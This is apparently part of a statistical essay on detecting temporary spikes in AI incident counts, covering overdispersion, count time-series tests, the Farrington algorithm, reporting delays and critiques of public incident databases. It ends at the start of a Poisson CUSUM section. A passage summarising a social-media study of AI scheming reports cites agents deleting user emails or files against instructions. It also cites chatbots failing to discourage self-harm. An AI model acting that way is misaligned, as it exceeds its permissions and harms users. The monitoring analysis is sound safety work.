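| 1.5 | 3.63 | 0.00014 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 0.0008 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 2.81 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

The scan's finding disappears once the dispersion factor reaches about 1.5. At 2.5, a developer who searched the year for something unusual has found nothing worth reporting. A developer who had written down those four weeks beforehand, for instance because a release was due at the end of week 30, still has a p-value of 0.0025. (A direct calculation with the negative binomial, for a total of at least 73 when 40 is expected, gives about 0.0026.)

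The 0.95 makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is, because the Bonferroni correction is too strict for overlapping windows. Allowing for the overlap would probably put the p-value around 0.3 or 0.4, still no reason to think anything happened. The other test from the previous section, R, did not detect the spike even with Poisson counts. Its value falls from 1.30 to 0.82, and about 97 percent of steady years would have a higher value.

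Correlation between weeks makes matters worse, because a high week then tends to have high neighbors. If σ² is the variance of one week and ρ_h is the correlation between weeks h apart, the variance of a sum over ℓ weeks is

ℓσ² × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − h/ℓ) × ρ_h],

with h running from 1 to ℓ − 1. In the INAR and INARCH models with one week of memory, ρ_h is α^h. For α = 0.3 and four weeks, the bracket is 1 + 2 × (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.027) = 1.55. For α = 0.6, it is 2.37.

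If the invented series had both a dispersion factor of 2.5 and an α of 0.3, the variance of the four-week total would be 155 instead of the Poisson 40. The signed root would fall to about 2.3, and the p-value for weeks named in advance would rise from 0.0025 to 0.012. A scan that divides every score by 2.5 would also favor long windows, because the bracket is 1 for a one-week window and 1.70 for an eight-week window.

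### Estimating the dispersion

The value of 2.5 is invented, and a real developer would have to estimate it. The obvious estimate, the sample variance of all 52 counts divided by their mean, would be too high because the spike inflates the variance, as it did for R. With Poisson counts, the estimate would be about 1.4 when the true factor is 1.

Leaving out weeks 31 to 34 removes this bias but introduces a smaller one. If nothing changed in those weeks, they were just the highest stretch of an ordinary year, and leaving them out makes the year's counts look less variable than they were. Using counts from before the release avoids both biases if the definition of an incident hasn't changed since.

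Another method estimates the variance as half the average squared difference between successive weekly counts, which works if weeks are independent. A spike affects this estimate mainly where the level jumps at the spike's two edges, so the invented spike would add about 1.3 to the variance instead of 4.9. But if weeks are positively correlated, neighboring counts are more similar and the estimate is too low. A correlation of 0.3 between successive weeks lowers it by 30 percent, although the developer needs a larger variance to allow for the correlation.

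A spike in the data also makes the correlation hard to estimate, because four high weeks in a row look like dependence. In an otherwise independent Poisson series, a spike like the invented one produces an apparent correlation of about 0.24 between neighboring weeks.

Pedeli and Fried deal with this by removing unusual events one at a time. They fit an INAR model, test for an event, subtract its estimated effect from the counts and refit the model, repeating until they find no more events. They inserted two temporary rises into a simulated series of 200 observations with α = 0.5, an average of 3 new arrivals and a true baseline of 6. The first least-squares fit gave α = 0.60 and an implied baseline of 7.4. After the corrections, the implied baseline was clearly better at 6.5, but α was too low at 0.45, and one of the three events removed was a false detection.

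Even a clean estimate is imprecise. With 48 independent weeks and an estimated factor of 2.5, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 1.7 to 3.9. This assumes roughly normal counts, and skewed counts would widen the interval. The whole interval lies above 1.5, so the imprecision is not a reason to accept the scan's result here. A developer who had estimated 1.3 would find the result harder to judge, because the interval would include values on both sides of 1.5.

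### A test that does not need the right distribution

Diop and Kengne designed their test for dependent counts whose distribution is unknown. The analyst only has to specify how the expected count depends on past counts, up to unknown parameters θ. In an INARCH model, for example, θ consists of ω and α. The test checks whether θ changed at one date and returned to its old value at a later one.

They estimate θ by maximizing the Poisson quasi-log-likelihood

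L(θ) = Σ [Y_t × ln λ_t(θ) − λ_t(θ)],

where λ_t(θ) is the expected count given the past. This is the ordinary Poisson log-likelihood without a term that doesn't involve θ. The "quasi" means that the formula is only a tool for estimating θ, and the counts needn't be Poisson.

The reason this works is visible in the slope of L. Each week contributes

(Y_t/λ_t − 1) × (the slope of λ_t with respect to θ),

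and at the true θ the first factor is zero on average as long as λ_t is the correct expected count. The variance and the shape of the distribution don't enter into it. So with enough data the maximum settles near the true θ, whether the counts are Poisson, negative binomial or something else.

The Poisson formula would still give the wrong margin of error, so Diop and Kengne calculate the margin from two quantities, J and I. J measures how sharply L curves at its maximum, and I measures how much the weekly contributions to the slope actually vary. The variance of the estimate is proportional to I/J² (with several parameters, J⁻¹IJ⁻¹). If the only parameter is a constant mean of 10 and the counts have a variance of 25, then J is 1/10 and I is 25/100, so I/J² is 25, the true variance. If the counts were Poisson, I would equal J and I/J² would be 10.

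To find an episode, the test splits the series at every permitted pair of dates k₁ and k₂ and estimates θ separately before, between and after them. It then calculates

C = (k₂ − k₁)/n^(3/2) × [(n − (k₂ − k₁)) × θ_mid − k₁ × θ_first − (n − k₂) × θ_last],

where the three θs are the three estimates. C is large if the middle estimate differs from the outer two. The test statistic Q is the largest value of C² divided by the estimated variance, or the matrix equivalent if there are several parameters. When the only parameter is a constant mean, Q is simply the square of R with a better estimate of the variance. Q therefore has the same weakness for short episodes, although Diop and Kengne mention that weights could increase its power.

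Diop and Kengne partly protect their variance estimate from the spike. They calculate the inverse of the variance separately for the first u observations, the last u and those in between, then average the three results. A spike in the middle of the series can distort only the result for the middle segment.

If nothing has changed, Q in a long series behaves like the largest squared distance between any two points on a Brownian bridge with one dimension per parameter. The 5 percent critical value is 2.97 for one parameter, 5.69 for two and 8.95 for three. Modeling the dependence between weeks raises the threshold because it adds parameters, so a developer should have a reason for adding them.

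The proofs need several assumptions:

- The form of the expected count is correct, and it never gets arbitrarily close to zero.
- The influence of past counts sums to less than 1 and fades quickly enough.
- The series is stationary within each regime, and the average fourth power of the counts is finite.
- If there is an episode, it begins and ends at fixed fractions of the series, so a longer series means a longer episode.

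The last assumption fits incident counts poorly, because a developer who collects five years of data instead of one doesn't expect a four-week spike to become a twenty-week one.

Diop and Kengne simulated series of 500 and 1,000 observations, some with no change and others with an episode running from 30 to 70 percent of the way through. When nothing changed, the test gave a false alarm in 3 to 7.5 percent of series, against a target of 5 percent. Each setting had only 200 simulated series, so chance alone can explain these differences from the target. The test detected at least 96.5 percent of the episodes, even with negative binomial counts. But these episodes were easy to detect because they lasted at least 200 observations and the average count fell by nearly half, doubled or rose fivefold.

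Diop and Kengne's real-data example is a temporary drop in daily admissions for respiratory disease among children under six. A children's hospital in Vitória, Brazil, recorded the counts over 413 days in 2008 and 2009. Using an INARCH model, Diop and Kengne obtained Q = 14.72, well above the critical value of 5.69. They estimated that the episode ran from late December to late March. In the fitted models, admissions average about 27 a day before the episode, 15 during it and 29 afterward. The averages before and after are similar, as the epidemic model requires, but the low period also falls mostly in the southern summer.

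The test can't be used on 52 weekly counts with the settings used for the hospital data. Those settings were v = (ln n)² and u = (ln n)^(5/2), both rounded down, which give v = 15 and u = 31 for n = 52. Each segment must contain at least v observations, so the shortest episode the test could consider would be 15 weeks, almost four times as long as the invented spike. The variance estimate also fails, because the first 31 weeks and the last 31 overlap, leaving no weeks between them.

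Switching to daily counts doesn't solve the problem, because a year of 364 days gives v = 34 and the spike lasted only 28 days. A developer could set v to 4, since the theory only requires u and v to grow more slowly than n, but they would then be estimating ω and α from four counts, and a critical value derived for long segments would mean very little. Diop and Kengne's method suits a developer with years of daily data and an episode that lasted months.

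### Telling an outlier from a shift

Rather than asking whether any parameters changed, Pedeli and Fried ask what kind of event disturbed the series. They add a term U_t to the INAR model. It is zero before week τ, and from then on it is a Poisson count with mean

κ × δ^(t−τ),

where κ is the size of the event and δ controls how it fades. With δ = 0, the event adds incidents in a single week, though some of these may carry over like any others. This is an innovation outlier. With δ = 1, the addition is permanent, a level shift. Values in between give a "transient shift" that fades gradually. For κ = 10 and δ = 0.8, the expected additions are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on.

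Their transient shift therefore differs somewhat from the temporary shift in the epidemic model, which stays high and then drops back. The transient shift might describe a jailbreak that people gradually lose interest in, but a fault that lasts until the day it is repaired fits the epidemic model's shape better. *Bayesian modelling of integer-valued transfer function models* (Pingal and Chen, 2024) distinguishes four shapes, adding a gradual rise to a permanent new level, but none of them stays high at a steady level for several weeks and then drops back.

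Pedeli and Fried offer two tests for such an event. The F-type test compares the squared prediction errors of the model with and without it. The score test checks whether moving κ away from zero would start to improve the likelihood, so it only needs the model without the event. The score test is better at detecting shifts when successive counts are strongly correlated, but the F-type test is far quicker. The F-type test also measures the event against the scatter in the data, so it should be safer for overdispersed counts than the score test, which uses the Poisson variance formula.

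If the analyst knows the date and type of the event in advance, the 5 percent critical value is about 3.8. If the analyst has to search over all dates and three values of δ (0, 0.8 and 1), the critical value in simulations of 100 observations is about 20 for the F-type test and 26 for the score test. If we treat the weeks in the invented series as independent, the best fit among those three values is a transient shift with δ = 0.8 that starts in week 31. Its F-type statistic is roughly 18 if the ordinary variance is 10 and roughly 8 if it is 25, so neither reaches the critical value of 20, although the first is close.

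The tests are better at detecting an event than at classifying it. They rarely misclassified a level shift in the middle of a series, but they often misclassified moderate transient shifts as outliers or as shifts that faded faster or slower. A slowly fading shift near the end of the series could also be classified as permanent, because there were too few later observations to show the decline.

The classification also depends on the model. Pedeli and Fried analyzed monthly cases in Greece from 2007 to 2020 of brucellosis, a bacterial disease people catch from animals and unpasteurized milk. A known outbreak occurred on the island of Thassos in the spring of 2008. With an INAR model, they found one innovation outlier, in May 2008, with a p-value of 0.078. With a log-linear Poisson autoregression, in which the logarithm of the expected count depends on the past, they found a transient shift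 in the same month and a level shift in July 2012, both significant at the 1 percent level. They prefer the INAR model because its prediction errors showed no remaining correlation. An analyst who had tried only the log-linear model would have reported a lasting rise in 2012 that Pedeli and Fried did not detect with the INAR model.

Fokianos and Fried developed the approach earlier for INGARCH models. Their *Interventions in INGARCH processes* gives score tests for events of known date and type, and handles several events by correcting for them one at a time. In *tscount*, Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried describe an R package that fits such models with Poisson or negative binomial counts, so a developer doesn't have to program them.

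Franke and colleagues point out that this approach only adds to the expected count and leaves the dependence on past counts unchanged. An event might instead change α, for example if users start copying each other's reports more. *Change detection in INAR(p) processes against various alternative hypotheses* (Pap and Szabó, 2011) presents separate tests for changes in the survival probability and in the number of new arrivals, including epidemic changes. The tests don't assume a particular distribution for the arrivals. Given a long enough series, they could help a developer tell a rise in new incidents from a rise in repeat complaints.

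### When to simulate the critical value

Most critical values in this field come from theorems about infinitely long series, and how long a real series must be for them to be accurate varies. Franke and colleagues warn that their main statistic approaches its theoretical distribution slowly. In Pedeli and Fried's simulations of 100 observations, an F-type test for a transient shift at a known date, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, gave false alarms about 8 percent of the time when α was 0.9 and close to 5 percent when α was 0.3.

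For a year of weekly counts, simulation is safer, especially if the counts are small or correlated or the developer has searched many windows. The usual method is the parametric bootstrap. Pedeli and Fried fit the model without any event, generate 500 artificial series from it, and calculate the largest test statistic in each, searching the same dates and event types as in the real data. If N of the artificial series have a largest statistic at least as high as that of the real series, the p-value is (N + 1)/501. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.002, and finer distinctions require more series.

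The search needs no separate correction, because every artificial series is searched the same way. The same method works for the scan. In the previous section, the simulation scattered 553 incidents at random over 52 weeks, which assumes Poisson counts. A developer with a dispersion factor of 2.5 should generate negative binomial counts instead, or INGARCH counts if the weeks are correlated. Otherwise the simulation will reproduce the 0.002, which is too low for counts that vary this much.

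Shuffling the observed weeks is an alternative that doesn't require choosing a distribution. Each shuffled year has the same counts as the real one, and therefore the same dispersion, but loses any correlation between neighboring weeks. A block bootstrap keeps most of that correlation by resampling runs of consecutive weeks. *Inference for multiple change-points in generalized integer-valued autoregressive model* (Sheng and Wang, 2024) uses both a parametric and a block bootstrap to put confidence intervals around the dates of changes. Fifty-two weeks contain only thirteen separate four-week blocks, so a developer with one year of data would probably do better with a parametric model and a few values of the dispersion factor and α.

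If the developer fits the model to data that include the real spike, the spike raises the estimated mean, dispersion and correlation, and the artificial series become too noisy. The p-value is then too high, so a significant result is still credible, but a non-significant result is weaker evidence that there was no spike. Fitting the model to earlier, undisturbed weeks avoids this, as long as the baseline has not changed since then.

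## When the baseline itself moves

The tests in the last two sections compare a few weeks with the rest of the series, so they require the rest of the series to be stationary. This means that the mean and variance stay the same over time, and the correlation between two weeks depends only on how far apart they are. The epidemic model allows one exception, the spike. If the baseline moves for some other reason, an analyst may mistake the movement for a spike or miss a real spike inside it.

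Incident counts have many reasons to move. Roughly,

expected count = use × incidents per unit of use × share that someone detects × share of those already reported.

Only the second factor measures how the model behaves, but a 50 percent rise in any of the four raises the count by 50 percent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about public incident databases, whose raw counts mix the frequency of harm with the scale of use and people's readiness to report.

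Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so a regression for the logarithm of the expected count can have a separate term for each factor. The regression is Poisson, or negative binomial if the counts are overdispersed. Each term adds its own assumption.

### Growth in use

Suppose that use was 50 percent higher in weeks 31 to 34 of the invented series because of a free trial. At the ordinary rate, those weeks should have had 60 incidents instead of 40. They had 73, so the excess is 13 rather than 33. The log-likelihood ratio is 73 × ln(73/60) − 13 = 1.3, and the signed root is √(2 × 1.3) = 1.6, compared with 4.45 when use was constant. Even if the developer had named the four weeks in advance, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05. After a search of 388 windows, there is nothing left to explain. (This calculation treats the baseline rate as known. Estimating it from the series lowers the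 root to 1.5.)

In a regression, this correction is a log-exposure offset, the logarithm of use added with its coefficient fixed at 1. Fixing it at 1 assumes that incidents are proportional to use. If the trial users mostly tried a few harmless prompts and left, 50 percent more use wouldn't bring 50 percent more incidents. If incidents grew only with the square root of use, the expected total would be 49 and the signed root would be 3.2. The developer can estimate the coefficient instead, but only if use varied enough in ordinary weeks.

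Dividing incidents by conversations can hide much of a spike if a faulty version makes people open new conversations to try again. For example, if incidents per task double and conversations per task rise by 50 percent, incidents per conversation rise by only a third. The number of users would be a safer denominator in that case.

Slow growth in use can also look like a spike. If use grows by 2 percent a week and a year's expected total is 520 incidents, the expected weekly count climbs from about 6 to about 16. The last eight weeks should have 118 or 119 incidents, compared with 80 if incidents were spread evenly over the year. That gives a log-likelihood ratio of 9.8, almost the same as the 9.9 for the invented spike, although the rate per conversation never changed. A fall in use can hide a real increase in the rate. If the incident rate rises by half during a holiday when use is down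 by a third, the count stays the same.

Mengesha and colleagues give a real example where accounting for usage changes the conclusion. They estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots included a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The estimate rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60 to 33 percent.

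These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on its own users to every chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, 59 percent of their simulations showed harm per conversation falling while use rose. About 10 percent showed both rising, and the remaining 32 percent were unclassifiable.

### Seasons and the Farrington algorithm

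Many products are used more on working days. Suppose a developer expects 1.8 incidents on each working day and 0.5 on each weekend day, which makes 10 a week. If the rate doubles on a Saturday, the expected count is 1.0, still below the daily average of 1.4. A model of daily counts therefore needs a term for each day of the week. Weekly totals avoid this problem, except in weeks with public holidays.

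To model yearly seasons, analysts usually add a sine and a cosine wave with a period of 52 weeks, which together can put a peak at any date. This assumes that the season is smooth and repeats every year. One year of data is not enough to check whether it repeats, and a term for "the four weeks after the summer holidays" would fit the invented spike perfectly.

Public-health agencies have the same problem with diseases that peak every winter. The Farrington algorithm is widely used to handle it. Paddy Farrington and colleagues published it in 1996 to monitor infectious diseases in Britain. Each week, it calculates an upper limit for the current count from past counts at the same time of year.

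1. **Comparable weeks.** The algorithm takes the counts from the same calendar week in each of the previous five years, plus three weeks on either side. That gives 35 counts. Comparing October with earlier Octobers removes most of the seasonal effect without a model of the season.
2. **Expected count.** It fits a log-linear trend through the 35 counts, drops the trend if the evidence for it is weak, and extends the result to the current week. It also estimates the dispersion factor.
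3. **Old outbreaks.** An outbreak three years ago would raise the expected count and help to hide a new one. If a past count lies more than one standard deviation above the fitted line, the algorithm divides its weight by the square of that distance and fits the line again.
4. **Upper limit.** The limit is U = μ × [1 + (2/3) × z × √(τ/μ)]^(3/2), where μ is the expected count and τ is the dispersion factor plus a small allowance for the uncertainty in μ. With z = 2.58, about one ordinary week in 200 should exceed it. The powers are there because counts are skewed, while their two-thirds power is nearly symmetric.
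5. **Alarm.** A count above U triggers an investigation, unless the last few weeks had hardly any cases.

The third step gives unusually high past counts less weight. Suppose 31 past counts are 10 each and four, from an old outbreak, are 20 each. The plain average is 11.1. With Poisson scatter, the four high counts are about 2.4 standard deviations above it, so each gets roughly a sixth of the normal weight, and the average drops to 10.2. Because only high counts lose weight, the baseline ends up slightly too low and false alarms slightly too frequent. A later version of the algorithm reduces this bias by lowering the weight only of counts at least 2.58 standard deviations above the average.

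With an expected count of 10 and Poisson scatter, U is 19.3. In the invented series, week 33 would exceed it with 21 incidents, and week 32 would fall just below it with 19. With a dispersion factor of 2.5, U is 25.6 and no week exceeds it.

A model released in June has no incident counts from earlier Octobers to compare with this October's. Even ChatGPT, which launched in 2022, doesn't yet have five years of history, and its users and features have changed a great deal since. Insurers have a similar problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that insurers can't start with limited cover and expand it as loss data accumulate, as they usually do, because the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, and the product will have changed by the time there are enough data.

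The developer could use the last eight weeks as the baseline. If the dispersion factor were known, this would cost surprisingly little, because U would rise only from 19.3 to 19.8 with Poisson scatter. But the developer has to estimate the factor too. With an estimate of 2.5 from eight weeks, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 10.4, which puts U anywhere from 20 to 48. A short recent baseline also can't separate a season from a fault, and it absorbs any slow deterioration. Borrowing history from the previous version gives more data, though the developer must then assume that use and detection have stayed comparable. (Users who are still on the old version make a better comparison.)

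### Late reports

If a developer dates incidents by when they happened, the latest weeks are always incomplete. Suppose half of all reports arrive in the week of the incident, 80 percent within one more week, 95 percent within two and all of them within three. The rate rises to 18 a week in week 31 and stays there. At the end of week 34, the developer would have the following expected counts:

| | Week 31 | Week 32 | Week 33 | Week 34 |
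|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Share reported so far | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Incidents reported so far | 18 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 9 |

When the baseline moves up with the incident count, a lasting rise looks like a spike that has already passed. A developer who was hoping the problem was temporary might well decide to do nothing.

Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay by dividing each recent count by the share of reports that has normally arrived by then. For week 34 that share is half, so the count of 9 becomes 18. The correction also doubles the chance variation, so this estimate has a standard deviation of about 6, compared with 4.2 for a complete count of 18.

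The method assumes that reporting delays match those in the past. If a popular post prompts people to report immediately, 80 percent of reports might arrive in the first week instead of 50 percent. An ordinary week with 10 incidents would then have 8 early reports, which the correction would double to 16. Dating incidents by when the report arrives avoids incomplete weeks, but it spreads a short spike over several later weeks and shifts its apparent start.

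In public databases, the delays can be much longer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Incident Database, which is drawn largely from news reports. Its autonomous-vehicle incidents had an average delay of 170 days, with a median of about 17 days in the fitted distribution. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median was one day and the average was 17 days. The nowcast for deepfakes could multiply the latest month's count by up to five.

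### Attention

People report more incidents when they are thinking about them. The usual correction is to add a measure of attention, such as search volume, to the regression. When Abraham and colleagues did this for the deepfake counts, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88 percent more incidents. The p-value was 0.121, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

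This correction assumes that attention affects reporting, but serious incidents also attract attention. If a new model version starts giving dangerous advice and newspapers cover it, searches and incident counts will rise in the same week, and the regression will attribute part of the real spike to publicity. Leaving attention out of the regression has its own risk, because publicity alone can then produce a false spike. A second count that doesn't depend on public reports would help, such as classifier flags on a fixed-size random sample of conversations.

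Incident databases can also attract attention. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become a "default business model". Four days later, a Guardian article called the post a study. Since the database collects news reports, such an article could lead to more submissions.

### A changed detector or definition

When real incidents are rare, a small change to a classifier can have a large effect on the incident count. Suppose the classifier scans a million conversations a week and flags ten, five of them real incidents and five mistakes. If engineers retune it and the mistakes rise to ten, the weekly count goes from 10 to 15. This is the same 50 percent increase that the free trial produced, and the cause would not show up in usage data.

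The correction starts with an annotated record of changes to the detector, covering the classifier version, the thresholds, the definition of an incident, the reporting form and the rules for merging duplicates. The analyst can then add a step to the regression at each recorded date. This method assumes that every change was recorded and that each one multiplied all later counts by the same factor. If the detector changed on the same day as the model, the analyst can't separate the two effects using the weekly counts.

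Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks lets the developer estimate the ratio between their counts and adjust the baseline. The estimate is imprecise when counts are low. If the old classifier flags 40 outputs and the new one flags the same 40 plus 20 more, the estimated ratio is 1.5, but the true ratio could easily be 1.3 or 1.7. If the developer has kept the old outputs, scoring all of them again with one classifier is better.

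In public databases, it is also unclear what counts as one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their chatbot study, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the 2025 entries summarized large numbers of cases. In a similar OECD collection, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After removing duplicates and summaries, Mengesha and colleagues had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

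### News reports against collision reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total miles once a year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check a public incident database against a nearly complete record, which is rarely possible for AI.

The database had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, covered in 565 media reports. It had no incidents in 57 percent of months and at most four in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. From January 2019 onward, the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

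Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", separately for each series. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.062. (The paper counts 85 months, although its dates span 74.)

That kappa slightly understates how well the database agrees with the California series. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the California series. Among the other 39 months, the phases matched in 13, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is still poor agreement.

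They then used an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages and adds a penalty for each extra stretch. It found three change dates in the database and five in the California record, of which two, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both. The two series moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, while the database's standardized risk score rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the following months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage. It wasn't statistically significant, but the score showed no sign of the fall in collisions.

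It is harder to say whether autonomous vehicles became more or less dangerous per mile, partly because the paper's p-values belong to different models:

| What the model estimates | Period | Trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million miles, ordinary regression | 48 months | −0.023 a month | 0.274 |
| Raw counts, ordinary regression | 2014–2025 | +0.006 a month | 0.775 |
| Raw counts, negative binomial | 128 months | +44% per 37 months | 0.007 |

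Only the first row takes mileage into account, and its decline could easily be chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than growing risk. That is plausible, since the fleets grew roughly a hundredfold, but the regression doesn't establish it. The denominator also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

The other two rows are hard to reconcile. Their slopes are almost the same, because 44 percent over 37 months at an average of 0.6 incidents a month is about 0.006 a month. The paper notes that only one model uses standardized time, but changing the units of time can't change a p-value. With the reported variance, an ordinary regression over 128 months should produce a p-value of about 0.005, so the 0.775 probably comes from a different period or version of the series.

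An appendix also describes the vehicle trend as a steep decline, with a rate ratio of 0.357. That figure may come from an earlier analysis that counted incidents by report date, since the paper mentions that this gave a falling trend, while counting by incident date gave a rising one.

### Did deepfakes spike?

The deepfake series has no official record to check it against. It contains 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, very few of them before 2023. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the counts for search interest and for exposure. They estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight deepfake tools on GitHub, giving less weight to older stars. They then looked for changes in what the adjustments left unexplained.

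In the main analysis, adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above average for the remaining 43 months. The paper describes this change as irreversible, which would make it a level shift rather than a spike.

Refitting the same data with a smaller penalty for extra segments puts adjusted risk at 0.69 standard deviations above average from January 2023 to January 2025, then at 0.05 for the last eight months. That resembles a temporary shift lasting two years. Yet the last eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the series. The adjusted figure fell because the GitHub measure of exposure had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the actual risk returned to normal or the exposure measure just outgrew the incidents. I think the raw rise is the more reliable finding, because GitHub stars measure interest among programmers, which may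 have little to do with how many people make deepfakes.

The 2022 date is also uncertain. Changing how quickly old stars lose weight moved the main break to September 2021 or February 2022. The paper links the break to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but elsewhere says Roop set off the explosion of 2023. The regression also included a curved time trend, which absorbs part of any lasting rise before the search for change dates begins.

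### Scheming reports on social media

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used posts from X instead of news reports. It looked for screenshots or shared chat logs in which an AI system appeared to be scheming, defined as covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. It also included related behavior, such as deleting files after being told not to. The study collected about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. One language model kept 183,420 of them, and a second gave 895 of those a score of at least 5 out of 9. After duplicates were merged, 698 incidents remained.

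Merging the duplicates was essential because a single incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts, more than the 65 separate incidents in the first 32 days of the study. The scoring was also consistent over time, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored all the posts that passed the first filter. On a test set of 52 posts, it agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

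The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. More talk about scheming therefore can't account for the whole increase, unless the kind of post changed as well. The statistical tests all point the same way, but they differ enormously in strength:

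| Test | Estimated growth | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First and last 32 days, Mann–Whitney test | 4.9 times | 5.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| First and last 32 days, Welch's t-test | 4.9 times | 8.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Poisson trend over all 152 days | 47% a month | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Poisson trend, controlling for both kinds of post | about 27% a month | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Negative binomial version | not stated | 0.006 |

The last p-value, 0.006, is the most informative because it accounts for the daily counts' dispersion factor of 1.8, which the Poisson models ignore. It almost certainly comes from the model with the controls, because the trend without controls would still be about ten standard errors from zero after this correction. A p-value of 0.006 is good evidence of a rise beyond the growth in posts, but much weaker evidence than 10⁻⁴² would be.

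None of these tests can establish that the rise was a spike, because the series ends at its highest level and there are no later weeks to show whether counts fell again. A steady trend doesn't fit perfectly. Constant percentage growth between the first and last months would have produced roughly 400 incidents in the 88 days between them, but there were 314. The increase came disproportionately at the end, which could mean a level shift, the start of a spike or an accelerating trend.

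The tests also don't show that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. The study has no data on how much people used these systems, and during those months companies released several agents that can edit files and run commands by themselves. If people used such agents five times as much, incidents would have risen fivefold with no change in the agents' behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that users may have become better at documenting what they saw. The controls for post volume don't rule out either possibility. They could also overcorrect, since a real increase in incidents would give people more to post about.

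### What public counts are good for

Abraham and colleagues argue that public counts can't support a judgment about risk without data on use and people who know the field. Their vehicle comparison is strong evidence for needing data on use, but their evidence for needing experts is weaker. Using only the incident database, they identified three turning points, which were Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. The first predates the comparison with the collision record. The other two fall six and two months after change dates in that record, both of which the algorithm missed when it searched the database. But the algorithm matched two other change dates to the month, so the researchers did not clearly do better, and they already knew what had happened. A fairer test would ask experts to date the changes in a series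 about an industry they know before they see the official record.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a more modest claim for their counts, comparing their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but a cluster of them can reveal a problem that trials missed. Similarly, a post can show that an agent deleted a user's files, but not how often agents do so. Their study also found many incidents that were missing from the AI Incident Database, so a monitor who waited for news coverage would have had little to investigate.

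Mengesha and colleagues partly defend imperfect counts. If a source always misses nine incidents in ten, the error cancels when an analyst divides one period's count by another's. This works only if the bias stays constant, which is doubtful during a burst of publicity. It also works best over long periods, which hide short spikes. In the invented series, the four high weeks raise the yearly total from 520 to 553, or about 6 percent. Mengesha and colleagues also note that their method treats a spike that has already reversed as a steady change.

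I think each position is right about a different decision. A sudden rise in public reports is enough reason to open an investigation, because looking into a false alarm takes little effort, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model has become more dangerous. The developer can settle that question much better than an outside monitor can, because it has the usage logs and knows when it changed its classifiers. An outside monitor can at least tell the developer which product and which weeks to check.

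## Raising an alarm while the counts are still coming in

If a developer monitors a newly released model by rerunning a retrospective test after every new count, each rerun adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the developer compares the running total of incidents with the baseline every week, using a two-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. After fifty weeks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 32 percent. This is lower than the 92 percent for fifty independent tests because each total includes the one before. The probability approaches 100 percent if the testing never stops.

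Correcting for the number of tests works only if someone fixes that number in advance, and monitoring usually has no planned end. Online detection methods therefore aim to make false alarms rare rather than to rule them out. The average run length is the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. Among rules with a long enough average run length, the developer wants the one that raises an alarm soonest after a real rise.

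The delay between the start of a rise and the alarm depends on when the rise begins and on the counts before it. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) describes the two standard worst-case measures of this delay. Pollak's criterion is the average delay for the least favorable starting date, ignoring cases where a false alarm came first. Lorden's criterion also assumes the least favorable counts before the rise.

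### The Poisson CUSUM

Suppose the baseline is 10 incidents a week and the developer wants to detect a rise to 16. A week with Y incidents has a log-likelihood ratio of

Y × ln(16/10) − (16 − 10) = 0.47 × Y − 6.

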